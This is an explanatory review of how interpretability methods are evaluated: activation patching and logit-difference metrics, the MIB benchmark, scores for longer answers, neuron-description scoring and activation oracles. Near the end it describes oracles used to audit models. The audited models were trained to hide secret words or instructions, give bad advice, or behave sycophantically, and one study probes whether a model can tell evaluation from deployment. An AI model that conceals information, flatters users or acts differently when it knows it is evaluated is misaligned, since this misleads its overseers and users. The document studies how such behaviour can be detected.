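Steering experiments on free text need a judge to read the responses. Most circuit research doesn't, because it uses tasks in which the next token is the whole answer. A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to carry out a particular task. These components are usually attention heads, MLPs (blocks that process each position in the text separately), and the connections between them.

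The best-known task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers try to find which of the model's components produce this answer.

### "Mary" against "John"

The main tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is "John". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. They then run the second prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one from the first prompt. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "Mary", that component carries information that helps to choose the name.

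The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 4 on the first prompt, which makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable as "John". On the second prompt it is −2, and patching one attention head raises it to 1. Dividing the change by the gap between the two prompts gives a normalized score:

score = (patched − second prompt) / (first prompt − second prompt) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

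This head restores half of the preference for "Mary". Researchers also patch from the second prompt into the first to find components whose loss destroys the preference.

The logit difference needs two competing tokens. A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't favor one name over another, and its effect cancels in the subtraction, as it should. If the metric were the logit of "Mary" alone, the same component would look important because it raises that logit.

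Researchers also need one position at which to read the logits. The end of the prompt works because the name should come next. If the model wrote "his friend Mary" instead, the name would come two tokens later.

Finally, the two prompts should differ only in the feature under study and match in form, length and tokenization (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Patching*). Otherwise the patched activation also carries incidental differences. Such pairs are easy to make from a template like the one about Mary and John, but much harder to make from natural text. Two news articles with different summaries, for example, would differ in nearly every word.

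For questions with several good answers, a logit difference makes little sense because there is no obvious pair of tokens to compare. Zhang and colleagues describe using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after patching instead. This needs no rival token, but it counts all shifts in probability alike, so it doesn't distinguish a component that pushes the model towards the right answer from one that pushes it away.

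### A benchmark of names, numbers and letters

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits on the same models and prompts. Its four tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The last two tasks are multiple choice with four options, so every answer is a name, a number or a letter. Mueller and colleagues checked that each name is a single token for every model they tested.

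Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts. In the multiple-choice tasks, these can reorder the options or change their letters, so that a different letter is correct. In the name task, the benchmark scores circuits with a counterfactual in which a third person gives the apple. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent". If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

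To score a circuit *C*, they let its components run normally and give all the others their activations from the counterfactual prompt. Write *m*(*C*) for the resulting logit difference, *m*(*N*) for that of the whole model, and *m*(∅) for the logit difference when every component has its counterfactual activation. Then

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

If the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for the alternative by 4 in the whole model, by 0 when every component is replaced, and by 3.6 in the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9.

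A large enough circuit is always faithful, since the whole model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot the results against size. Their main score is the area between this curve and a line at 1, so 0 is best. Randomly chosen circuits score about 0.7 on this measure.

Finding circuits by exact patching is slow because it takes a separate run for each connection on each example. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has about 10,000 connections. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all the connections at once. The best overall, EAP-IG-inputs, averages the gradients at several points between the original prompt and the counterfactual. The table gives its distance from perfect faithfulness, with dashes where the benchmark has no result.

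| Task | Answer | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Name | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Number | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Colour of an object | Letter | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Science, easy | Letter | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | Letter | – | – | – | 0.22 |

Llama's circuits are almost perfectly faithful for names and arithmetic but much less so for hard science questions. So even when the answer is one letter, good results on templated prompts don't guarantee good results on more realistic questions.

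Some of the dashes come from the need for one-token answers. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of arithmetic because these models split numbers into digits. Llama can write the sum of 13 and 25 as one token, "38", but Gemma has to write "3" and then "8", so no single position contains the whole answer. Other dashes reflect low accuracy, since there is little point in looking for the circuit behind a task the model can't do. GPT-2 Small got only 6% of the colour questions right. Gemma and Qwen got only 65% and 37% on addition, so a strict accuracy rule might have excluded them from arithmetic anyway.

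The logit difference can also fail to show what a model would write. When the models could produce any token, Llama gave the right name only 71% of the time, compared with 99% for the much smaller Qwen. This may be because Llama often ranked a continuation such as "his" or "a" above the right name, which the logit difference misses because it compares only two names.

Exact patching did not reliably perform best. On the names task, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 Small but 0.49 for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was slow. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, and removing several together can have a different effect.

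A second score, the area under the faithfulness curve, measures how well circuits do the task, whether or not they behave like the whole model. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. Gemma's best result on the names task was 3.20, so its circuits favoured the right name, on average, about three times as strongly as the whole model did. Such circuits may help to find components that support an answer, but they describe Gemma's behaviour poorly.

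The other half of the benchmark tests methods for finding particular quantities inside the model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and a researcher replaces the activations thought to represent the carry with those from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If those activations represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of replacements that give the predicted answer. For Llama, the best method averaged 54% across layers and reached 65% at the best layer. For Gemma, which writes one digit at a time, the same method averaged 31%, and Mueller and colleagues consider Gemma's results no better than chance. They think tokenization probably explains the difference between the models.

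The best method across these tests learned from the expected answers which directions to use. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

### Small gains in the shared task

In a competition later in 2025 that used the same benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another noticed that some connections helped on some examples and hurt on others, so it filtered out connections without a consistent effect.

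The combined method raised the second score for GPT-2 Small on the names task to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.30 for exact patching. On the main score, improvements over the best earlier method were at most about 0.01. The public and private tests for colour questions have only 50 questions each, so differences that small may not be meaningful. Some entries did considerably worse than existing methods; for example, the one that filtered connections scored 0.45 for Llama on colour questions, where the best earlier score was 0.09.

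Arad and colleagues recommend combining methods as a promising direction. The competition can't show whether this would help with longer answers, because it kept the benchmark's one-token tasks for finding circuits.

### Single words and first tokens

More recent studies state similar restrictions. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (June 2026) limit their study to "single word predictions using greedy decoding", in which the model always picks its most probable token. Their prompts look like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". The counterfactual prompt names Bill Gates instead, so the answer becomes "English". The two names must have the same number of tokens and occupy the same positions.

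Hochman and colleagues look for a minimal set of layers that must process Merkel's name for the model to answer "German". They skip as many layers as they can without changing the answer. For most facts, several layers were necessary, often with unused layers between them, and at least one other set could also produce the answer.

The single-word answer makes this search possible, because after each change the model either still outputs "German" or doesn't. If the prompt asked for a paragraph about Merkel's childhood, her mother tongue might come up late, indirectly or not at all. Because there are alternative routes to the answer, a set of layers that is enough for one prompt may not be the set the model uses when the prompt is worded differently.

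Zhang and colleagues include answers that take several tokens, such as "Turkmenistan", but write that they "use the first target token throughout". This lets them compare two tokens at a single position, but it doesn't check the rest of the name. It would fail for a pair like "South Korea" and "South Africa", because both start with the same token and their logit difference is always zero.

Some of their tasks do allow many correct answers. One prompt is "The plan lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 60 makes sense. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of continuing with the number *y*, the score is

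score = sum of *p*(*y*) for *y* above 60 − sum of *p*(*y*) for *y* up to 60

Here it doesn't matter whether the model gives 63 or 85 the higher probability. But the method works only because each answer is one token and a researcher can list all the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also try to avoid matched prompts. They reword each prompt five times and look for patterns in the gradients that stay the same, rather than comparing the prompt with a counterfactual. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the ten attention heads this method ranked highest all belonged to a 26-head circuit that earlier research had identified. EAP-IG, which uses counterfactuals, did equally well on its first ten and better on the full ranking. The rewordings must end with the same token as the original and lead to the same answer, so the method still depends on having one position. They still used matched prompts to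 evaluate the results.

### Reducing a citation to one bracket

A free-text behaviour can sometimes fit this format if it begins with a recognizable token. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studies when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation to an answer. The model receives a document, a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and instructions to cite the document only if the model used it. After the answer "Kampala", the next token could be "[", which starts a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence. The logit difference between these two tokens measures the model's preference for citing.

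Van Dort and Heuss made the matched prompt by replacing the document with an irrelevant one of similar structure. They found that many attention heads and MLPs contributed to the decision. Corrupting one head removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one head usually recovered only 10% to 30%. Citing seemed to depend heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. This would be a weak reason to cite, since a document can mention Uganda without supporting the answer.

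A component that contributes to a model's preference for "[" over a full stop might make citing more likely, or it might only make ending the sentence less likely. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they can't always separate the two. In ordinary text, a model that doesn't end the sentence could add a clause about Uganda's history instead of a citation.

They also tested the components on 6,808 questions that came with several documents. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.001 to 0.024, a large relative gain, though almost every answer still failed. The true rate may be higher, because the test didn't count phrases like "from Document 1" as citations. The bracket was a less reliable marker here than in the controlled prompts because the model could phrase its citations differently.

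### Two ways to score longer answers

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) observes that almost all research of this kind uses one-token outputs. In an appendix, Sun proposes two measures for longer outputs. *P* denotes the original model's probabilities, and *P*′ denotes its probabilities after a researcher changes a component. The prompt is *p*, the answer's tokens are *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and the tokens a correct answer should have are *e*₁ to *e*ₙ. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

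Next-token patching adds up the changes at each position:

next-token score = sum over *i* of *D*(*P*(*t*ᵢ given *p*, *e*₁…*e*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ *P*′(*t*ᵢ given *p*, *e*₁…*e*ᵢ₋₁))

At every position, it assumes that the model has already written the correct earlier tokens. Joint-token patching drops this assumption and compares the probabilities of whole answers:

joint-token score = *D*(*P*(*t*₁…*t*ₙ given *p*) ‖ *P*′(*t*₁…*t*ₙ given *p*))

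For two tokens, this equals the divergence at the first position plus the average divergence at the second, where the average runs over the first tokens the original model might write.

Next-token patching and joint-token patching can give different results. Suppose the expected answer is "born in Houston", but the model starts with "born" 60% of the time and with "raised" the other 40%. Changing a component has no effect except after "raised", where it causes a divergence of 0.5 at the next token. Over the first two tokens, next-token patching gives 0 because it doesn't measure what follows "raised". Joint-token patching gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

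Next-token patching takes so little computation that researchers can calculate its score exactly. Each test needs only one run of the original model and one of the changed model, because a single run over the expected answer gives the probabilities at every position. To calculate the joint-token patching score exactly, researchers would have to consider every possible beginning of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token answer has about 10⁸⁹ possible sequences for its first 19 tokens, so they can only estimate the score from samples. Sun says that the measure takes a lot of computation and requires approximations.

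Sun used next-token patching to study addition in Gemma-2 2B with numbers of up to eight digits, a task that the benchmark's circuit tests exclude for this model. The important connections and the model's accuracy both depended on which of the two numbers was longer, although their order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy differed by more than 20% in some cases. The measure was therefore useful for answers of several tokens, but each addition has one correct answer, so the expected tokens were known in advance.

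With free text, it is less clear what the expected tokens should be. Suppose a model writes a 20-token answer and gives each token a probability of 0.9, given the ones before it. The exact sequence then has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Much of the other 0.88 may belong to equally good paraphrases. If changing a component lowers each probability to 0.8, the probability of the exact sequence falls to about 0.01, but the model may just prefer a different wording. Both of Sun's scores can rise even if the meaning hasn't changed, because they compare only tokens.

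When there is no correct answer to compare with, Sun suggests using the model's own response. The model runs once on the prompt followed by blank padding as long as the response, and once on the response. Patching activations from the blank run into the second run shows which components the model needs to reproduce that response. This removes the need to write a matched prompt, but the result applies to only one wording, and a different sample might give a different circuit.

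### The same facts in short and long answers

If circuits for short answers are to explain longer ones, a model should at least handle the same facts similarly in both. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* with 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. Each topic had five short questions, each about one fact, and one long question that asked for all five facts. They gave the questions to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with a reference.

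Nearly every model's short and long answers were either both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts. For most of the other facts, the short answer was right and the long one was wrong. The models got only about 30% to 50% of the facts right, so two unrelated sets of answers would have matched in this way on roughly half of them.

In these percentages, two answers count as consistent if both are right or both are wrong, even when the answers differ. In one example, the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE. A model that answers "264 to 243 BCE" in one format and "264 to 241 AD" in the other is counted as consistent because both answers are wrong. Every model was wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both.

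On the other hand, the judge's mistakes may exaggerate the disagreement. Gemini agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its errors were independent, about 12% of the facts would look inconsistent even for a model that answered every fact equally well in both formats. The real share of inconsistent facts is probably smaller than a quarter.

Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. It was also higher after a run of correct facts (57% after four) and lower after a run of errors (24% after three). Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as a correct answer or an error making another of the same kind more likely. But popular topics would produce runs of correct facts, and obscure topics would produce runs of errors, even if one fact had no influence on the next.

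They then looked for the components behind the answers in four Qwen models. For each model they chose 30 facts that it got right in both formats and 30 that it got right in only one, 240 in all. They set the output of each attention head and MLP to zero and measured how much the logit of the correct token fell. Then they added components to a set, most important first, until the set recovered 90% of the original logit. They did this for each token of an answer. Since the same fact can take a different number of words in the short and long versions, they matched the most similar tokens between the two.

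This procedure lacks the matched prompt and the rival token that one-token studies rely on. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found counterfactuals for long answers too difficult and laborious to write, so they used zeros instead, which can put the model in a state it would never reach on real text. Without a rival token, a component that raises all logits can look important. The researchers still needed a known correct answer and had to find where it appeared in the text.

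| Overlap between short and long answers | Right in both | Right in only one |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components as a share of all components in either set | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Shared components as a share of the smaller set | 0.552 | 0.499 |

If the short and long answers each used ten components and shared five, the two measures would be 5/15 (0.33) and 5/10 (0.50). So even when a model got a fact right in both answers, only about half of the components in the smaller set also appeared in the other. A circuit found from the short answer could therefore miss many of the components that matter in the long one.

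Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also used six similarity measures to predict whether a model got a fact right in both formats or in only one. The predictions were correct 76% of the time (up to 78% according to the abstract), compared with 50% for guessing. One of the measures, which compares the importance rankings of attention heads for the two answers, worked about as well alone as all six together.

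The overlap may differ between the two groups simply because, for facts the model got right in only one format, the study compares a run with a correct answer to a run with a wrong one. Different components would probably matter in those two runs even if both answers were short. The low overlap for facts the model got right in both formats is more relevant to whether circuits carry over, but it is hard to judge without a baseline. Comparing two wordings of the same short question would show how much overlap to expect when answer length stays the same.

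## Checking written descriptions of neurons and activations

A circuit shows which components help produce an answer, but researchers also want to know what each component represents. They often describe this in words, such as "this neuron responds to days of the week", where a neuron is a single number in an MLP's activations. Because such a description is free text, they check it by using it to predict something they can measure inside the network.

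### Predicting activity token by token

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read snippets of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, then wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. To test the description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token in a text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This method, called simulation scoring, applies the idea of simulatability to one neuron instead of a whole model.

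An example from the research group EleutherAI shows how a description can be too broad. A feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but its description mentions only the word "stop". If the test text consisted of "don't stop now" and "the bus stop", the description would match both phrases, but the feature would respond only to the first.

| | don't | stop | now | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
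| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.63. It would be 1 without "the bus stop", so the score depends on whether the test text includes a counterexample.

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Most scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. A score that high was supposed to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

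Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, doubted that even these descriptions were accurate. The score came from only ten snippets, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. They gave the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". The description will get a perfect score unless one of the five random snippets contains "2001". If one snippet in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

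To look for such mistakes directly, they took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated on them in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for strings that did activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those fitted the description. This gives two measures:

precision = share of the fitting strings on which the neuron activates

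recall = share of the strings activating the neuron that fit the description

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, whereas simulation scores depend mostly on predicting the strong activations correctly. Still, someone who used these descriptions to find every neuron that responds to a topic would miss many of them.

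Some of the descriptions were also ambiguous. One reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague. With a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items", evaluators have to decide whether mozzarella counts before they can count errors. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, and they suggest that a programming language might work better than English for writing explanations.

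### Sorting snippets instead

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) treats a description as a classifier. It studies features from sparse autoencoders, which are active on very few tokens, so whether a feature is active at all matters more than how strongly. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each new snippet.

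Suppose the test has 50 snippets that activate the feature and 50 that don't. The model correctly flags 45 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second. It is right on 90% of the activating snippets and 80% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Activating snippets make up half of this test but, according to Paulo and colleagues, less than 0.01% of the relevant text. Out of a million ordinary snippets, at most 100 would activate the feature. With the same error rates, the model would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 200,000 others, so fewer than one in 2,000 flagged snippets would activate the feature. A description can therefore score 0.85 and still be far too broad to find the feature in real text.

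A related method, fuzzing, marks certain tokens in a snippet and asks the model whether the marks are in the right place. A description that names the right word but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is one reason Paulo and colleagues recommend using several scores. They also found that the rank correlation with people's ratings of 81 descriptions was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Detection's main advantage over simulation is therefore its lower price. Scoring 100,000 features by detection with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $600, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation.

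Descriptions based only on the snippets that activated a feature most strongly were precise, but they failed on many snippets where the feature was weakly active. Descriptions based on the whole activation range covered more of these snippets but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues tested every description on ten snippets from each tenth of the range. Testing only on the strongest activations would have favoured the narrow descriptions and hidden their failures on weak ones.

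Some features activate too rarely to test. In one large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features in each layer never activated in 10 million tokens, and about another 15% activated at most 200 times. This was partly because the snippets were shorter than those used in training. With snippets of the training length, only 5% of the features never activated.

### Effects on the output

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test what activates a component, but not what the component does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences, and the same description of its inputs would fit both.

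Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects on a model's output with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. Replacing the activations of neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as using random neurons on most tasks, with a modest advantage only for numbers. Using neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the test was fair. But no single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any task they tried, which suggests that describing neurons one by one was part of the problem.

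These prompts have one-token answers, like the ones in circuit research. Paulo and colleagues instead let the model write freely while they intervene on a feature. One feature scored only 0.6 on detection, but activating it made the model write words associated with reputation. Their intervention score measures how much easier it is to guess the description after reading the altered text:

score = average log *p*(description given altered text) − average log *p*(description given ordinary text)

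If the altered text makes a description ten times as probable, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. Interventions are compared only at equal strength, because a very strong one can make the model repeat the same words, which makes its description easy to guess. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some descriptions may look bad because they cover what activates the feature rather than how it affects the output.

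Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, test whether a description fits both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplify or suppress the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", producing 12 short texts. They produce two more sets of 12 using other randomly chosen features. A judge model reads the description and tries to pick the matching set, so guessing would be right a third of the time. As in the suggestion to hide a real summary among fakes, the output is free text, but the judge chooses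 from a fixed set of options.

"Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions" compares three ways to write a description of a feature. MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights and uses the tokens that score highest. TokenChange uses the tokens whose logits amplifying the feature changes most.

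| Descriptions that passed (%) | Gemma 2 features, input | Gemma 2 features, output | Llama 3.1 neurons, input | Llama 3.1 neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Data from all three | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |

MaxAct's descriptions of Llama neurons passed the input test 86% of the time but did barely better than guessing on the output test. Someone who used those descriptions to choose neurons for steering would learn almost nothing about the likely effect. On one set of Llama features, MaxAct did better on the output test than VocabProj, passing 71.8% of the time compared with 64.2%. This is an exception to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' claim that MaxAct does worse on outputs than the other two methods across all models and feature types.

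The two descriptions of a feature can also complement each other. One feature activated mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these suggest that the feature represents trade wars and bidding wars.

Broad descriptions can pass both tests. If a feature responds to "don't stop", a description that mentions only "stop" will pass the input test as long as one of the five sentences contains "don't stop" and none of the neutral ones activates the feature. In the output test, the description has to beat only two random features, which are probably unrelated to it. Failures are also hard to interpret, because even a good description fails if a rare feature activates on none of the ten sentences and the averages tie at zero. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn that the output test is fairly noisy.

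Descriptions of outputs did help with features that never seemed to activate. The researchers built prompts from the tokens these features promote and activated 576 of the 1,850 features. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so they may be weak evidence of when the features activate in ordinary text.

### Training a model to explain activations

In all this research, the model that writes the description sees examples of texts or tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train a model to write it from the feature itself, which they insert where the embedding of a word would normally go. They also train models to predict the results of two kinds of experiment:

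- **Patching:** how the model's answer to "Paris is the capital of" would change if some of its activations came from "Rome is the capital of".
- **Removing a hint:** how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without the words "Hint: A".

Researchers can run both experiments, so the correct answers are known. The explanation also follows a template, so exact matching can score it. The table shows how often different explainers got the whole result right when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

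| Explainer | Patching (%) | Removing a hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. The hint test results may have a simpler explanation, because the explainer started as a copy of Qwen and can read the question, so it can partly predict Qwen's answer by answering the question itself. On feature descriptions, Llama 3 8B explained its successor Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their activations resembled those of the model under study, so similar activations may matter more than being the same model.

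Feature descriptions don't have known answers in the same sense. Li and colleagues used published descriptions as the reference, and a judge model rated the trained explainer's agreement with them at 76 out of 100. This rating measures resemblance to another description, much as BLEU measured resemblance to a human explanation. But the explainer's simulation score was 45.1, slightly higher than the published descriptions' 43.3, so when the two descriptions differ, the reference may be wrong.

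### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, aim for a model that can answer any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, after the second layer, the researchers add an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h*, rescaled to the same length:

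new activation = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

The training data has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from. Only the first kind resembles an open-ended question.

Most of the tests have a short known answer. In one, the oracle had to name a secret word that models were trained to hint at but never say. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability tool. In another, a model followed an instruction that it wouldn't reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best other tool.

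A third test, PersonaQA, uses models trained on facts about invented people. The model reads only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle has to name her favourite food. On the open-weight models, the trained oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained one. The models under study could answer over 80% of such questions themselves when they replied freely, but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no test would therefore have badly underestimated how much the models had learned here.

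The free-form test used models trained to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the original and retrained models, and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" A second model, the auditor, read the answers and wrote a hypothesis about what the training had changed, which was scored out of 5 using a rubric. The oracle averaged about 2, the same as an earlier method. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the subject of the bad advice, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure there was anything more to find in these models. The score also depends on the auditor, since a capable one can draw a good hypothesis from a poor description.

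### Scoring answers in free text

Researchers have tried several ways to score an oracle's longer answers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares them with a reference using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares token embeddings. It uses both metrics even for classification, where a wrong label could still share most of its words with the right one.

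*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces AObench, a set of tests that covers two common complaints, that oracles invent details and that their answers are often too vague to be wrong. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on better questions, it made more specific claims, and at first more of them counted as hallucinations. An oracle that always answered "the model is working through a problem" would never hallucinate by this measure.

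With all their changes, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 after adjusting for chance, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Both scores are still low. The judges are also a weak point, since Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a language model to tell good answers from bad ones even with an explicit rubric.

An oracle's written answers can be less informative than its logits. On a yes-or-no test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it tended to say "No" regardless of the question. But the gap between its logits for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues recommend the logit measure. It better tests whether the oracle can detect sycophancy, but someone who reads only the answers would still see "No" nearly every time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation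 Awareness* (2026) also relies on logits. It asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, presents the two options in both orders, and compares the logits of those two words.

Sampling several answers can help filter out guesses. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised its accuracy to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. Agreement is easy to count here because the answer is one word.

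A natural language autoencoder avoids both the reference answer and the judge. One model describes an activation in two or three snippets of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations / variance of the real activations)

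If the error is 30% of the variance, FVE is 0.70. FVE measures how much of the activation the text preserves, which is probably the nearest thing to a known answer for a free-form description. A high FVE doesn't show that a person would understand the text correctly, because the second model may use details of wording that mean nothing to a reader.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

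An oracle can answer correctly just by reconstructing the text, because activations contain a lot of information about nearby words. Researchers call this text inversion. If a review says "the acting is superb", an oracle that recovers those words can report a positive sentiment without using any information about how the model processed them.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether activations add anything beyond the original text by removing them and giving the explaining model only the text and the question. On some of the tests that earlier studies had used, the activations seemed to add nothing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the text from the activations and answers from that. It adds that an oracle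 is itself a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

PersonaQA and the secret-word test are better in this respect because the answer isn't in the text. AObench includes a more general check, which takes activations from identical tokens that followed different passages. An oracle that only recovers the nearby tokens should give the same answer each time. Different answers suggest that it recovers more than those tokens, but the answers may be wrong, and the oracle could still be recovering the earlier passage rather than anything the model inferred from it.

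The number of activations also affects how the oracle compares with a model reading plain text. In one test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the activation from the last token and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B, given the full text and the same question, did about as well as the oracle did with 20 activations. The oracle with 50 activations therefore had a small advantage over reading the text, though both did badly.

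An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, a study from July 2026, oracles given extra training on a concept became unable to name it. A linear classifier could still find the concept in the oracle's own activations. The oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer. An auditor therefore can't treat an oracle's failure to name a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

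Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same task using all the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this experiment only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held across all tasks, oracles could still show which activations contain a piece of information, but they would be no more useful for monitoring a model than reading its text.
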